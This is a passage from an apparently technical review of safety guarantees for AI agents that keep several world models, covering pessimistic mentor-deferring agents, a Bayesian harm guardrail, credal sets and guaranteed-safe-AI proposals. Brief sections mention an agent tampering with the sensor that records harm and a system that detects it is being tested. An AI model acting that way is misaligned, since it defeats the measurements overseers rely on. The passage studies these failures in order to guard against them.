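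The theorem applies to beneficial events as well as harmful ones, and the mentor can still cause either. It also covers only the action that finally causes the event. In one of the paper's examples, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action that earns 1 and another that earns 0.5. The agent learns to favor the better action, whatever β is. An observer watching the choices will therefore eventually become 99% certain that they don't come from a fair coin, an event that would be unlikely if the mentor made every choice. If the theorem covers this event and β is high, the choice that finally convinces the observer is probably one of the mentor's, even though the agent's earlier choices made the event so likely.

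The proof assumes that the agent's set of models contains the true one and that its list of possible mentors contains the real one. Rewards must lie between 0 and 1, and those the agent receives must stay above some positive minimum. A program must also be able to detect the event within the computing limits that define the set of models. Unlike the bounds of Chen and colleagues, the theorem doesn't require that the agent can recover from its mistakes. It also differs from the theory of robust Markov decision processes, which needs roughly known transition probabilities everywhere, including in the failures the agent is supposed to avoid.

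This agent can run only with very simple sets of models, because calculating the probabilities and planning are both intractable in general. The paper's algorithm goes through every possible sequence of actions, observations and rewards up to a horizon. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a tolerance of 0.01, the horizon is 459 steps. Even with only two possible actions, two observations and two rewards, there are more than 10⁴¹⁴ sequences. The performance results also hold only in the long run and set no limit on how long the agent takes to match its mentor.

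### Trusting the most alarming plausible model

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses a related idea to check one proposed action at a time. It compares the models to a committee of equally credible experts, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. The committee's highest estimate of harm is always at least as high as the correct expert's, whereas a majority vote could overrule that expert.

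Real models are not equally credible, so the method has to decide which ones still count. Suppose three models assess an action:

| | Probability given the data | Predicted chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 0.1% |
| Model B | 9% | 2% |
| Model C | 1% | 60% |

The average chance of harm, weighted by the models' probabilities, is 0.87%. A guardrail that rejects actions above 1% would allow this one if it used the average. If it used the highest estimate, it would reject the action with or without model C, because that estimate is 60% with model C and 2% without it.

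Bengio and colleagues keep a model if its probability is at least a fraction α of the total for that model and all the more probable ones. Model C stays at α = 0.5% but drops out at α = 5%. They prove that the highest estimate among the remaining models is at least the true chance of harm at every step, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

α < δ × (prior probability of the true model).

As with the pessimistic agent, this holds because the true model's probability is unlikely ever to fall far below its prior. If that prior is 1% and the designer wants 95% confidence, α has to be below 0.05%. But the designer doesn't know which model is true and so can only guess its prior. If the prior is one in a million, α has to be below 0.000005%. The guardrail may then keep so many models that, for almost any action, at least one of them predicts harm.

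The prior matters much less when the observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution. The true model's prior only has to be positive, because the evidence eventually favors that model over every other, and a low prior only delays this. Suppose the true model starts at 0.1% and its only rival at 99.9%, and each observation adds 0.1 on average to the true model's natural log odds. The two models are about equally probable after 69 observations.

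With enough independent data, the guardrail can multiply each model's probability by the chance of harm that model predicts, then use the prediction of the model with the highest product. In the table, this is model C, which again gives 60%. The theorem guarantees that the method eventually becomes valid but doesn't specify when.

An agent that chooses its own actions doesn't collect independent data. If a robot never enters a corridor, its data will never change the relative probabilities of models that differ only in their predictions about that corridor. Bengio and colleagues consider independence unrealistic and prefer the more cautious bound for safety-critical decisions.

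They tested both bounds on a game with ten actions. Each action has ten features that are either on or off, and its average reward is the number of its "on" features that appear on a hidden list. There are 1,024 possible lists, all equally likely at the start. An episode lasts up to 25 steps, but if a reward exceeds a threshold, the game explodes and the episode ends. The agent favors actions with high expected rewards, which makes an explosion more likely.

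A 95% guarantee in this game requires α below 0.00005. With α close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected an action, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail that used the average prediction, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The bound for independent data, whose assumptions the game violates, was about as conservative as the other bound with a low α.

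The experiment favored the method, since the true list was always among the 1,024 possibilities and a computer could check them all. Even so, getting the guarantee meant giving up most of the reward. Less strict settings were also unreliable for dangerous actions. With a large α, the estimates exceeded the true risk more often overall than the theorem guarantees, but they were usually too low for actions with a 50% chance of explosion.

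Bengio and colleagues also consider errors in the record of harm. Suppose one model predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when a sensor records it. Their predictions match until the sensor fails, so earlier data can't show which one describes real harm. With a small enough α, both are likely to stay in the set. If the model of real harm predicts that tampering with the sensor is harmful, the guardrail could block the first attempt to tamper with it.

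### When the set leaves out the true model

The pessimistic agent's theorem and the harm bound both assume that at least one model in the set is exactly right, so neither applies if every model shares an error. MOPO's bound and the bounds of Chen and colleagues also rest on assumptions about how the models relate to reality, which a designer can't fully check.

More data may not help in that case. Bengio and colleagues note that, with independent observations, the probability concentrates on the models that predict the data best overall. Those models can still badly underestimate a rare harm. If an accident has a true probability of 0.1% and a model puts it at 0.001%, the error lowers the model's average log-likelihood by only about 0.004 per observation. A slightly better prediction of ordinary movement would easily offset that.

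One reply is to make the set so broad that it almost certainly contains the truth. Cohen and Hutter suggest including every world model that a computer program could approximate. This makes the assumption much easier to accept but the calculation much harder. It also leaves most models with very little prior probability. If each extra bit of program length halves a model's prior, as is common in this theory, a true model that takes 100 bits to describe starts with a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. The formula for the pessimistic agent would then guarantee nothing unless 1 − β was even smaller, or a long period under the mentor had first raised the true model's probability.

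Another reply is to let each hypothesis be a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, so that the hypothesis is correct if reality lies anywhere inside the set. Isaac Levi called a closed, convex set of distributions a credal set. The agent chooses the action whose worst expected result across the set is best. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) studies an agent that repeatedly chooses among several options, each with its own unknown credal set, from which an adversary may pick a different distribution on every round. For certain families of hypotheses, Kosoy proves a limit on how far the agent falls short of the best result it could guarantee if it knew the sets.

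In the earlier warehouse example, a robot that keeps repeating its first success makes at least 99 deliveries in 100 trips if the depot never moves, but it may make only one if the depot moves after the first trip. Under a weaker hypothesis, the depot can be at either end on every trip. A robot that plans for this chooses an end at random and averages 50 deliveries however the depot moves, as long as the moves don't depend on its choices. It gives up about half the deliveries it could have made with a stationary depot in return for a guarantee that needs much weaker assumptions.

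A hypothesis can also describe only part of a system's behavior. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) includes models that make a prediction about only one recommended action in each state. For that action, the model only sets a minimum for the average of a quantity that combines the immediate reward with a score for the next state. Such a model can be accurate for a safe route through a building without describing the rest of the building. Bengio and colleagues list bounds based on partial explanations as an open problem for their method, because a complete model of the world would usually be too large to work with.

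Two papers from 2026 continue this work. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* applies it to planning in a finite setting, with hypotheses that add a fixed offset to the usual probabilities. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* examines when this kind of learning is computationally feasible. It contrasts the problem with a related one that has efficient methods but assumes the learner knows the credal set from the start.

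Imprecise hypotheses weaken the assumption but don't remove it, because real behavior still has to stay within the limits of at least one hypothesis. Wider limits are more likely to hold, but they lower the result that the agent can guarantee. A hypothesis that allows anything is always correct, but it gives no reason to prefer one plan over another.

### Several models in guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose that an AI system should come with a quantitative safety guarantee built from three parts: a world model, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks the system against both. The world model may be a single model, a set of models or a probability distribution over models. It should handle both ordinary Bayesian uncertainty and uncertainty to which nobody can assign a single probability.

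They also want the world model to cover every future effect relevant to safety and, where feasible, to include too much rather than too little. If a robot's foot slides between 8 and 12 millimetres, a model that allows anything from 5 to 15 is imprecise but still useful, because a plan that is safe for every slide in the wider range is safe for the real ones. Engineers can check a range like this without knowing the exact law of friction, though on a wet floor the foot could still slide farther than the model allows.

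Dalrymple and colleagues regard randomized simulation as stronger evidence than ordinary testing, but not as enough for high confidence. Any such test assumes that its conditions resemble those the system will meet later, which may not hold over long periods or if the system can tell that it is being tested. They also describe how redundant parts, such as an ensemble of models that looks for malicious inputs, can strengthen a guarantee if they fail independently. The measurements of shared error in language models and separately written programs show how risky it is to assume independence.

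Methods for guaranteeing safety remain mostly research proposals. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design among its research areas. The world models it describes range from probabilistic causal models to reliable abstractions of physical laws, and it acknowledges that they are still hard to build. Yu's survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that accurate predictions alone don't make a system safe, because errors in its observations, memory, planning or execution can also lead to unsafe decisions.

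*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn both a predictive model and a simpler symbolic version of it that a verifier can analyze. It cites earlier work on learning world models with measurable abstraction error. A measured error could replace the unproven estimate in a guarantee like MOPO's, but only if the measurements cover the situations the planner seeks out.
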